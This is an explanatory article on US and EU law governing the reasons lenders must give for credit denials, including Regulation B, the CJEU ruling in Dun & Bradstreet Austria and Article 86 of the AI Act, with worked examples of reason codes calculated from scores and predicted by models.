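Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US federal law against discrimination in lending, a lender that denies credit must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply give whichever reason the applicant would find most useful. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, which applies whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision.

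### What a US lender must state

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that covers denials, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, normally in writing. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

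The official commentary on the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If a lender's system never used debt, "too much existing debt" does not meet it, even if every loan officer would agree that the debt justified a denial. The commentary applies the principle to several kinds of decision:

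- A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scores, and may not leave out a principal one. It must give the actual factor even if nobody can see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- If a person makes the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed in the applicant's record.
- If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then denies her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then denies her, the reasons must come from both stages.
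- If a single fact triggers an automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.

A lender's old files may contain denials of all four kinds. A model trained on them learns which reason usually goes with which application, but it cannot learn which stage a reason came from unless the files also record how the lender reached each decision.

The commentary also bars lenders from using an explanation of another model's output as their reasons for a denial. A lender that uses a credit score must separately disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Those factors do not count as the lender's reasons for the denial, which may have depended on something else.

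In other ways the rule requires little. It doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had moved too recently. An applicant who reads "number of recent inquiries" learns that inquiries mattered, but not how many would have been acceptable.

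### When the true reason is not on the list

Many lenders choose reasons from a standard list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten sample forms, four of which notify applicants of a denial or similar action. The sample form lists 23 reasons and has a space for another, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

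A lender could easily train a model to choose among those 23. But the appendix warns that a lender does not comply by checking the closest reason on the form if that was not the factor it used. If a model marks down applicants who recently changed their phone number, and the nearest listed reason is "length of residence", the lender must write in the phone number change instead.

A system built on TED's merged classes could give a reason only if the experts had already used it. The fixed list of reasons helps an auditor, but it becomes a legal problem when a decision depends on something the experts never wrote down.

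### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, on how these rules apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use models so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a denial, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. An endnote added that methods that explain a model after the fact, such as feature attribution, only approximate the model. A lender must therefore be able to validate them, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

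The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders that use AI may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons do not accurately reflect their own. The law firm Adams and Reese quotes the circular's warning to lenders who "simply select the closest factors" from the list.

Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", because it was still reviewing which guidance to keep. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

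The withdrawal did not change what a lender must state. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and the notice left the regulation, its commentary and its appendix unchanged. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule. The main loss is the explicit statement about validating approximations. Lenders now have to infer for themselves that they can hardly know their reasons are accurate without some validation.

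The change in enforcement may matter more. In the same notice, the CFPB said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, noting that state and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

### Reasons calculated from a score

Lenders traditionally derive reason codes from the score. For example, a lender might add up points for three factors and approve anyone with at least 90.

| Factor | Points available | Applicant's points | Points lost |
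|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Credit history | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Inquiries | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 65 | 65 |

The applicant scores 65, so the lender denies her. She lost the most points for debt, then inquiries, so the lender gives the codes for those two as its main reasons. The same points determine the decision and the reasons, so the lender can't cite a factor that isn't part of the score.

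The commentary describes two methods, which compare the applicant with other people instead of with the maximum. One uses the average points for each factor among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the averages for all applicants. A lender may use a different method if it produces results substantially similar to those of either one. Suppose applicants near the pass mark average 42 points for debt, 30 for history and 19 for inquiries, and all applicants average 30, 34 and 27.

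| The applicant's shortfall against | Debt | Credit history | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Applicants near the pass mark | 22 | −5 | 9 |
| All applicants | 10 | −1 | 17 |

All three methods pick out debt and inquiries, but the last ranks inquiries first. An applicant who receives the reasons in that order might work on inquiries first, but even with full points for them she would score 85 and be denied again. With 25 more points for debt, she would score 90 and be approved. Both reasons accurately describe what the lender scored, and Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her which one would have changed the decision.

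### Reasons predicted from past cases

Suppose the lender replaces the points system with a model trained, as in TED, on past applications, decisions and the codes that officers chose. The model denies the same applicant and outputs "short credit history", because officers often chose that code for people who had recently moved, as she has. Under the old system, her credit history lowered her score by only 5 points. The model may have given it more weight or none, because the training doesn't require the code to match what the model used to decide.

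The model might also output a plausible code, such as "too much existing debt". But it was trained to choose the code an officer would have chosen, and the legal test is whether the code matches the factors the system scored. Even a score as high as TED's in the loan experiment would not show that the lender complied.

Predicted reason codes are easier to defend when an officer makes the decision. The reasons must then describe what she reviewed, so a model that has learned how officers explain their decisions could draft the notice for her to correct. This works only if she reviews the file and makes the decision herself.

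A lender can also make the decision with a complex model and calculate the reasons separately with an attribution method. The attributions take the place of lost points, but they are estimates. To check them, the lender could replace the applicant's debt with the average for people near the pass mark, run the model again and see how much her score rises.

### The EU ruling on "meaningful information"

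In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. These include many decisions outside credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

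A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was incorrect.

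The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must describe the real process, much like the American commentary's phrase "actually considered or scored". If the profiling that led to the refusal differed from what the agency had described to her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

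The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, because the purpose of the right is to let her contest the decision.

For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, meaning an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The applicant in the points example might learn that she would have got the loan with €5,000 less debt. This is more than Regulation B requires lenders to disclose, and the lender can test it by running the model again. But a counterfactual can be true without describing the model's steps, so it may not satisfy the demand for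 the procedure "actually applied". The ruling leaves national courts to decide how much detail that demand requires.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected its method. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

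### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the EU's AI Act, adds a second right. A person can ask the deployer, the organisation using an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

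The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education and, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 requires only that a decision be made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can cover a loan officer who follows a recommendation. But it has no equivalent of "actually applied" or "actually considered". A deployer could describe the system's role correctly and still give the wrong reason for its recommendation. Courts have yet to settle whether such an explanation would count as meaningful.

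Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, so formally that article already applies. However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The most natural reading is therefore that nobody can rely on Article 86 against a lender until December 2027, although no provision states this and a court could disagree.

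The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never changes its design might therefore never have to answer a request under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The GDPR right applies in the meantime and has no exemption for systems already in use.

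### How often stated reasons are wrong

CK had grounds for suspicion because she was refused on the basis of poor credit while holding a document that showed very good credit standing. If the agency had told her that her score was low and blamed the wrong factor, she would have had no contradiction to point to.

One case can't show how common the problem is. None of the experiments described so far compared the reasons in lenders' denial notices with what the lenders' models had used, and none tested language models on a lender's live decisions, so they don't give a mismatch rate for lending. The closest figure is the share of explanations that misled every observer in Mayne and colleagues' study, but it doesn't measure how often reasons are false, because a false reason can still lead an observer to a correct prediction.

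A mismatch can also be deliberate. Liedeker and colleagues replaced features in their medical explanations with ones that experts found more relevant. That was reasonable in a study of which formats physicians prefer, but a lender that edited its reasons this way could omit a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids.

A lender could measure its own mismatch rate as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of 1,000 recent denials.
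2. For each one, change one factor at a time to the average for applicants near the pass mark, and record how much the score rises.
3. Count a mismatch if a factor missing from the notice raises the score more than one of the stated reasons does.

If 30 of 1,000 notices failed, the estimated failure rate would be 3%, and the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 4%. Three failures in a sample of 100 would give the same estimate, but the true rate could be from under 1% to over 8%. The test would miss factors that matter only in combination, so a low failure rate would not prove that the notices were accurate.

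People outside the lender cannot do this. An applicant knows her own details, the decision and the names of a few factors, but not the pass mark, what else the model scored or how it treated other applicants. She can't honestly resubmit her application with a lower debt until she has paid some of it off, and by then her other details may have changed too. The new application may also add a credit inquiry.

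A consumer group could collect notices from many applicants and check whether those denied for "high debt" really had high debt. But 95% of the notices from the model that decides only from inquiries would pass this check.

The expert whom the Vienna court appointed in CK's case wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. Even then, CK would need to see other people's results to verify the account, so the expert also asked for a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Under the ruling, if the agency objects that such a list contains other people's protected data, it must give the list to the authority or court, so CK may have to rely on officials to make the comparison.
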